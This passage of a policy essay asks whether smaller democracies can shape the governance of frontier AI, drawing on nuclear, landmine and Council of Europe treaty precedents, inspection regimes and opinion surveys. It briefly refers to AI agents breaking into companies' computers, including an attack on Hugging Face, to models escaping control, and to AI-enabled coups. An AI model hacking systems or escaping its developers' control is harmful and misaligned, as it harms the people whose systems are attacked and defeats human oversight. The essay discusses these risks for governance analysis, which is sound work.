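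Finnemore and Sikkink also say that it matters which states adopt a norm, not just how many. Some states are critical, meaning that the norm's purpose suffers without them. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they made landmines, and both came to support it in 1997. No critical state has supported the nuclear ban. For frontier AI, the United States is the most critical state and China is next, so a hundred other signatures would not make up for the lack of theirs.

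The content of a norm matters too. Research suggests that campaigns do best when they seek to protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to victim is short, as when a child steps on a landmine. Loss of control of AI doesn't fit this pattern, because the worst harm has not happened and experts disagree about how it would. An attack on a hospital by an AI agent would be much easier to campaign on, but a campaign that relied on such cases might produce good rules on hacking and none on the larger danger of losing control of AI.

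The theory describes past successes better than it predicts new ones. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why the turning point comes when it does, or how to recognise it in advance. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty also show that governments can drop a norm after adopting it.

### The initiatives that few people remember

These cases are all well known, which makes small states look more successful than they are. The General Assembly adopted a Swedish resolution on the same day in December 1961 as Aiken's. It was based on Foreign Minister Östen Undén's plan for a club of countries without nuclear weapons. The UN asked governments on what terms they would join, but the club never formed. In 1957, Poland's foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, proposed keeping nuclear weapons out of Poland, Czechoslovakia and both German states. NATO governments rejected his plan because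 they relied on those weapons to balance the larger Soviet army.

The Marshall Islands were less successful in court than Vanuatu. In 2014 they brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because only those three had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. In 2016 the judges dismissed all three cases because they found that no legal dispute existed. They were evenly split on the case against Britain, and the president's casting vote decided it.

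Nobody has a full list of such attempts, so the share that succeeds is unknown, though it is probably low. The successes are also hard to measure, because historians who write about Aiken naturally put him at the centre, and the superpowers might have reached a similar treaty without him. A government can still reasonably accept a low chance of success when it risks as little as Ireland did, a few diplomats' time, on something that could affect everyone. It should be more careful with plans whose failure would be expensive, such as a trade war with the United States.

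### What carries over to AI

Governments owned the nuclear weapons and the test sites, so an agreement among governments could be enough to restrict them. Frontier AI belongs to private firms, which smaller states can also press directly. While the US government was refusing the landmine treaty, Motorola and more than a dozen other American companies promised to stop supplying parts for mines. Campaigners had publicly embarrassed the companies, which had little to lose because the parts were a tiny share of their business. Frontier models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so embarrassment alone would hardly make them give those models up.

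Slowness is a worse problem. The table shows how long the main initiatives took and what the most important states eventually did.

| Initiative | From first step to result | What the most important states did |
|---|---|---|
| Irish resolutions | 10 years, to a treaty in 1968 | Wrote most of the treaty and joined it, though France and China waited until 1992 |
| Seismic experts | 20 years, to a treaty in 1996 | Stopped test explosions, but the treaty is not in force |
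| Warhead checks | No real use since 2007 | Joined exercises |
| Landmine ban | 14 months | Stayed out |
| Nuclear ban | 4 years | Stayed out |
| 1.5 °C goal | 6 years | Accepted the goal and missed the cuts it required |

The landmine ban was by far the quickest, at 14 months, partly because its supporters stopped waiting for the large powers. But a frontier model can become ordinary in that time, so negotiators would do better to agree on a procedure and let a technical body update the details, as members of the ozone treaty do when they tighten limits on chemicals it already covers.

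Small states can gather less technical evidence about AI than Sweden could about nuclear tests. Seismic waves cross borders, so a Swedish scientist could study a Soviet test without Soviet permission. A training run sends out no such signal, so outsiders need permission to learn what happens inside a laboratory. They also have to be trusted to protect what they are given. Thorhallsson and Steinsson recall that early in the Cold War the United States refused Iceland access to intelligence because Iceland could not store it safely. A government that asks for unreleased models or confidential test results should expect to be asked whether it can keep them secure.

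The position of a neutral go-between may be weaker too. *The Role of Small Powers in the Outbreak of Great Power War* (Sweijs, 2010) argues from European history since 1815 that small powers help keep the peace when alliances are loose and the ranking of the great powers is settled, but make matters worse when blocs are rigid and the ranking is in doubt. The study is about war, so its findings apply only roughly to AI. But the ranking in AI is certainly in doubt, and the draft American letter about Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, would have stopped members from joining rival initiatives. Ireland belonged to neither bloc, whereas Norway, Finland, Canada and the Netherlands are in NATO.

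A smaller state is most likely to succeed when, like Aiken, it proposes something the leading powers already want. The United States and China both have reason to keep their strongest models away from thieves and terrorists. A smaller state could propose that developers protect their models' weights to a common standard, and that other governments help to catch people who steal them. This would place few demands on the leading powers and would confirm their lead, as the nuclear treaty did. For the same reason, it would do nothing about accidents in their laboratories. Other countries might also refuse to police a technology that they weren't allowed to share. The states that renounced nuclear weapons in 1968 were at least promised help with nuclear power.

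The seismic group is the better model for restraint by the leading powers. A smaller state could propose a standing group of government experts to work out how to check compliance with limits on AI, with no mandate to decide whether there should be any limits. American and Chinese officials could join without conceding anything, and if an accident or an election changed their governments' minds, the methods would be ready. The conferences that the Netherlands and South Korea started on military AI dealt with some related issues, but they asked governments to endorse principles, which the United States and China could refuse to do.

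Sweden's group could wait eighteen years for negotiations to begin because nuclear explosions shook the ground in much the same way in 1994 as in 1976. An AI group would have to redo much of its work every year or two. It would also need scientists representing each of the two governments, and no one at Singapore's meeting in May 2026 represented the American government.

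## What cooperation costs democracies

Small and middle powers that hope to change what the United States and China do with AI depend on the rules, courts and open trade that also protect them in other matters. Costa Rica, which has had no army since 1948, sued Nicaragua at the International Court of Justice after Nicaraguan troops set up camp in 2010 on land that Costa Rica claimed. The court ruled that the land was Costa Rican, and in 2018 it ordered Nicaragua to pay about $379,000 for environmental damage, which Nicaragua paid.

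Rules are less reliable against a great power. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of about 100,000 people, won a case at the World Trade Organization in 2005 against American restrictions on online gambling. Two decades later it was still seeking compensation.

Small states need rules whether or not they are democracies, but democracies have an extra reason to want them. Voters can decide only what their own government controls. If Norwegian hospitals depend on an AI model that a foreign government can switch off, Norwegian voters cannot decide whether it stays on.

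### Carney's speech and the reaction to Shenzhen

Carney gave the best-known account of this dependence in his speech to the World Economic Forum, *Davos 2026* (2026). He said countries like Canada had always known the rules-based order was partly a fiction, because the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them. Canada went along with it because American power kept sea lanes open, supported a stable financial system and helped countries settle disputes.

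He thinks that bargain has ended, because great powers now use tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce others. A great power can manage alone for a while, but a middle power that negotiates alone with one has to accept the terms it is offered. He therefore wants different coalitions for different problems. On AI, he said, Canada was working with similar democracies so they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning the dominant states and the companies with the largest data centres.

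Carney borrowed an example from Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who later became president. A greengrocer under communism puts a party slogan in his window to avoid trouble, though he doesn't believe it, and the system survives because every shopkeeper does the same. Carney asked governments to take their signs down. By that standard, governments that sign a declaration on AI without intending to act on it are doing what the greengrocer did.

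The audience gave Carney's speech a standing ovation, but Trump was unimpressed, according to Berry and Shelton (2026) in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'*. Despite its critical title, *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (Benner, 2026) called the speech by far the best statement yet by a Western leader of how middle powers can cope.

Ten months later Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way summit, in Shenzhen. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called it a colossal mistake for large countries to think they could decide the world's fate alone (PRO TV Chișinău's *Ce au pus la cale Trump, Putin și Xi*). Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, recalled the Yalta conference of 1945, where three powers divided Europe, and said Europeans would never let that happen again. Trump had not consulted European allies widely beforehand, according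 to a Politico report summarised in Adevărul's *În noua ordine mondială, Europa nu mai are un loc la masa*.

One paragraph of the three leaders' short declaration bears on any future AI authority, though the declaration doesn't mention AI. They wrote that the principle of state consent is of "paramount importance" and that the International Criminal Court "and other similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). None of the three countries belongs to that court, which issued a warrant for Putin's arrest in 2023. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *After the aftermath* argues that the text reflects an order that great powers manage with little regard for limits on themselves. An AI authority that could act against a state without its consent would be the kind of body the three leaders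 object to.

Other observers welcomed the meeting. Mail & Guardian's *The Shenzhen Summit Was Not a Photo Op* (2026) argues that Asian countries gain when the three powers talk, because they suffer early from wars and fuel shortages. The three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. This was still more than existed in February, when the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired. Digi24's *Mark Carney, despre inițiativa privind denuclearizarea din centrul trilateralei Trump* reported that Carney himself cautiously welcomed the focus on nuclear weapons. Smaller democracies have good reason to want the great powers to talk, as long as they can take part in talks about their own security.

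Commentators disagree about whether the middle powers can organise. Bertoldi and Buti, in *After Shenzhen, Europe Should Convene the Middle Powers*, want the EU to take up Carney's idea and call a summit with a few concrete priorities. They believe American technology companies now need foreign markets more than those markets need their products. Gideon Rachman, in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), is more doubtful. He thinks smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

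### Shared values or China

An agreement that prevents catastrophe has to include China, whose developers are closer to the frontier than any others outside the United States. Many democracies would rather build AI rules on human rights, and they have written one treaty that does so. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024.

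The Council of Europe (2024) treaty requires governments that join to make sure that AI respects human rights and that nobody uses it to undermine elections, courts or the separation of powers. It leaves large gaps for anyone worried mainly about frontier AI.

| Matter | Rule in the convention | Effect on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies, and companies acting for them | The convention applies in full | Covers a ministry that uses a model |
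| Other companies | Each government must address the risks, but may choose between the convention's principles and "other appropriate measures" | Duties on developers can differ by country |
| National security | Governments may leave it out, if they respect international law | An intelligence agency's model can escape the rules |
| National defence | Outside the convention | Military models escape |
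| Research before release | Outside, unless testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law | Much of the work inside laboratories escapes |
| Oversight | Each government sets up its own independent mechanism and reports on what it has done | No foreign inspectors |

The exception for testing could matter in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, because AI agents that break into other people's computers may well interfere with those people's rights. Governments must also share relevant information about risks that arise in research. But a developer could train a very dangerous model without affecting anyone's rights until the model escaped or someone stole it.

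The convention gives governments a lot of freedom in how they treat private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them, and the EU said it would do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the convention's treatment of public bodies and companies to its negotiation within the Council of Europe. EU Monitor notes that the Council's statute also explains why the convention leaves out defence.

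By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The United States had signed under Biden but not ratified, and Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway had not ratified either. China had not signed. Because it took no part in the negotiations, it could join only after the convention was in force, and only if every existing party agreed to invite it. It would also have to promise to respect the independence of judges, but the Communist Party controls China's judges.

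Supporters of such a treaty have good arguments. A deal that left out rights might help the Chinese government repress its citizens, for example if the deal led to better ways to monitor researchers. And a state with independent courts is easier to hold to its promises, because its citizens can sue it.

But an accident in a Chinese laboratory could hurt Norwegians as much as one in California, however many democracies had signed a convention on rights. Narrow deals, such as the existing US-Chinese incident channel or Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons, at least address that danger without requiring anything of Beijing that would threaten its political system. They also commit states to less than the convention does, since the channel doesn't oblige either side to report anything.

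Democracies faced a similar choice in the Cold War. In 1972 the United States agreed with the Soviet Union to limit missiles, without asking it to free any prisoners. Three years later 35 countries, including both superpowers, signed the Helsinki Final Act, a non-binding text that combined security commitments with a promise to respect human rights. In 1977 Havel and other Czechoslovaks founded Charter 77, which demanded that their government keep that promise. The government jailed several of them, and communist rule lasted another twelve years. Still, the dissidents could cite a promise their government had signed, and the superpowers had limited missiles without waiting for it.

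Governments could do the same with AI, because the convention lets its members make other agreements on the same matters that are consistent with its purpose. Canada could join a narrow safety pact with China and keep its commitments on rights. The pact would conflict with those commitments only if it required something like secret monitoring of researchers.

### Disagreeing with the country that defends you

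Most European democracies, along with Japan, South Korea and Canada, rely on the United States for part of their defence. The US government rejects global rules on AI, so supporting them can mean opposing it in public. Britain and France have dealt with this differently.

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missiles | From a stock it shares with the United States | Builds its own |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused, as the United States did | Hosted and signed |
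| Call for Control, September 2026 | Not on the launch list | Not on the launch list |
| Own initiative in late 2026 | Offered to broker a deal through the G20 | Launched the voluntary Paris Call |

Britain gave its own reasons for refusing to sign in Paris, and nobody outside its government can tell how much the American position influenced that decision. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which also suited the Trump administration's priorities. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, Britain signed a technology partnership with the United States. The United States suspended it within three months over trade disputes, including one about Britain's tax on digital services, and in June 2026 refused to exempt Britain from the Anthropic cut-off. Carney had warned in Davos against hoping that "compliance will buy safety". Britain's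 experience fits that warning, although it might have been treated worse if it had been less accommodating.

France has more freedom because it doesn't need American missiles, and it has kept its digital tax. But it did not use that freedom to back mandatory tests. It left the Call for Control to others and then wrote its own call. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies affirm a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. Macron wants France to compete in AI, so commercial interest may explain his choices better than fear of Washington does.

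Military dependence does not reliably predict what governments do. Estonia, Norway and Germany need American protection more than France does, and all three were on the Call's launch list. Canada, Japan and South Korea signed the Paris statement that Britain refused to sign.

There is still a reasonable case for deferring to Washington, because these texts create no duties and a government that quarrels with its protector over one risks valuable support for very little. Ukraine shows what losing American support can mean in a war. Its forces use a military satellite system from Elon Musk's company SpaceX to launch drones and intercept attacks, and the company has intermittently throttled the service, according to the AP report in The Straits Times. Estonia has to consider that kind of dependence whenever it disagrees with Washington.

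The counterargument is that deference leaves the next dissenter more isolated, and a country that acts alone is the easiest to punish. Carney adds that countries "earn the right to principled stands" by making themselves harder to punish. Some are trying to do so. According to the Élysée, France and Finland held the first meeting of a joint nuclear steering group in October 2026. Europe will need American forces for years, so for now its governments have to choose which disagreements are worth the risk. A binding rule backed by real tests would justify that risk better than another declaration would.

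### Inspectors, secrets and the power to stop AI

Democracies already let foreign inspectors into private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows international inspectors to visit commercial chemical plants. The US Senate approved the convention 74 to 26, but Congress attached conditions. The president may refuse an inspection that he thinks threatens national security, and inspectors may not send samples to laboratories abroad.

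This precedent shows that a constitution with strong property rights can allow inspection, and how a parliament can weaken a treaty it approves. An AI treaty with the same two conditions would let a president keep inspectors out of the most important data centre in the country, and inspectors would have to do all their other analysis within the United States.

Declarations need no parliamentary vote, so governments can sign them quickly and without defending them in parliament. Binding agreements usually need one. The European Parliament gave its consent to the Council of Europe's convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Norway's constitution requires a three-quarters majority in parliament to transfer certain powers to an international organisation. Norway would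 probably need that majority to join an AI authority that could give direct orders to Norwegian companies. The American constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. These requirements slow an agreement down, but once approved, it is harder for the next government to abandon quietly.

Legislators also need to know whether the agreement works, but much of the evidence would have to stay secret. Publishing an inspection report could reveal how to steal a model or get dangerous help from it. Several democracies let a small committee of legislators read intelligence files, and a similar committee could read inspection reports. Everyone else would have to trust its members. Governments could still publish how many inspections took place, how many they refused and how many found a breach, since those figures wouldn't help anyone steal a model.

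Inspectors may also collect more than they should. In the 1990s the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to find and destroy banned weapons. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that their intelligence services had used the operation to listen to Iraqi military communications. After that, any government that wanted to keep inspectors out could call them spies. A Chinese official would remember this if American experts asked to enter a data centre.

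A body that could halt AI development would have far more power than one that only inspects it. It might stop a small country's laboratory and leave a powerful member's alone, or delay a model because it helped people get round censorship. The constitution of Interpol, the international police organisation, forbids it from handling political cases, yet authoritarian governments have used Interpol alerts to pursue critics abroad. In 2017 Italian police briefly detained Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist with German citizenship, while an alert requested by China was still in Interpol's system. Interpol deleted the alert in 2018, more than twenty years after the request.

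Great powers can also control such a body through its leadership. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons treaty. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The organisation survived, but every later director knew about his dismissal. An international labour tribunal later found it unlawful.

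Some limits would reduce the danger. An authority could have the power to stop a training run but not to take the model, and its orders could expire after a few weeks unless a wider group of states renewed them. It could publish its reasons and let companies appeal to independent judges. But a government that feared an imminent catastrophe would not want to wait for an appeal. If the judges could suspend an order during the appeal, a developer might finish the run before they ruled.

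Supporters of an authority point out that somebody will hold this power anyway. The US government stopped two models in June 2026 with a single letter. An international body with published rules, subject to a court, could be more restrained. But voters could not remove it the way Americans can vote out a president who abuses the power. So the details of its appointments, budget and courts would matter at least as much as its technical skill.

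### The case for a democratic lead

Many people who worry about AI also worry that restraint would let an autocracy get ahead. Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* made the best-known case for a democratic lead. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the technology's benefits with countries that supported it. This would give more and more states a reason to join, and the holdouts would eventually find it better to stop competing.

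Democracies can reasonably fear that slowing down would let an autocracy take the lead in AI. An autocracy with far better AI than anyone else could watch its whole population and coerce its neighbours, and it might never face another successful uprising. A democracy that had slowed down in good faith would have no way to undo that. If a democracy held the lead, its courts and free press would give some protection against abuse of that power.

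Amodei has since put more weight on caution. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still wanted to deny China chips, but mainly to give democracies time to build AI more carefully. He also warned that democratic governments and AI companies, including those like his own, might misuse AI to take power. By September he was asking the Security Council, where China and Russia have permanent seats, for agreements that every state could support. Altman has moved in a similar direction. In July 2024 he argued in the Washington Post for an American-led coalition to prevail over authoritarian AI, and two years later he too asked the Council for shared ways to measure risk.

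A lead and an agreement are compatible in principle, because a country that is ahead can slow down for longer before a rival catches up. Suppose a democracy is twelve months ahead and an agreement halves its pace. A rival that secretly kept to the democracy's old pace would gain half a month every month and catch up in two years, or in one year if the lead were six months. Inspectors would have that long to discover the cheating, and less if the rival stole a model or was closer than anyone knew. The risk of slowing down therefore depends on how large the lead is and how good the inspectors are. Trump accepts that the lead is large but wants to keep it without an agreement.

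Critics reply that a race is dangerous for democracies even if they win it. An AI system that its developers can't control is just as dangerous when it is built in a democracy, and the pressure to stay ahead gives developers a reason to skip tests. A race also concentrates power at home. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought argued that leaders who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could replace many of them. A government that built such systems in secret to beat China could later use them against its own citizens.

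The first race for the atomic bomb supports both sides. The United States began its project partly because scientists feared that Nazi Germany would get there first, which would have been terrible. But the project continued even after American investigators found, late in 1944, that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. Only a few leaders in Congress knew what the project's money was for, and Harry Truman learned the details after he became president. The United States held its lead for four years, during which the Soviet Union became no more democratic. Soviet spies had copied much of the American design, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

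Other democracies can also object that the lead would not be theirs. Amodei's plan depends on the leading democracy sharing its AI with the rest, and in June 2026 the American government cut off its closest allies along with everyone else. Five months later its president joined Xi and Putin in warning international courts about their powers. A Dane should probably still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but it would be a mistake to treat that lead as a substitute for rules that protect Denmark.

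### What the public wants

People in most countries say they want international rules on AI. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Seventy percent thought AI regulation was necessary. Seventy-six percent expected international laws to play a part, compared with 69 percent who expected national governments to regulate AI. The researchers recruited about a thousand people in each country online, so the results are less representative of people who rarely use the internet.

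People are much less willing to trust particular regulators. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries how much they trusted several governments to regulate the use of AI effectively. It interviewed about 28,000 people outside the United States and a separate American sample. The table gives the share in the median country.

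| Regulator | Share who trusted it to regulate AI effectively |
|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% |
| The European Union | 53% |
| The United States | 37% |
| China | 27% |

The share of people who trusted their own government ranged from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece. Among Americans, 44 percent trusted theirs and 47 percent did not.

MIRI proposes an AI authority run jointly by the United States and China, the two least trusted regulators on Pew's list. The European Union would find it easier to win public support for leading a coalition. But neither survey asked people to choose between a safer model and a better one, or whether foreign inspectors should be able to enter a company in their own country. Support for international rules could fall once people had to accept such trade-offs. It could also have risen since the surveys, which both came before AI agents broke into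 real companies in the summer of 2026.
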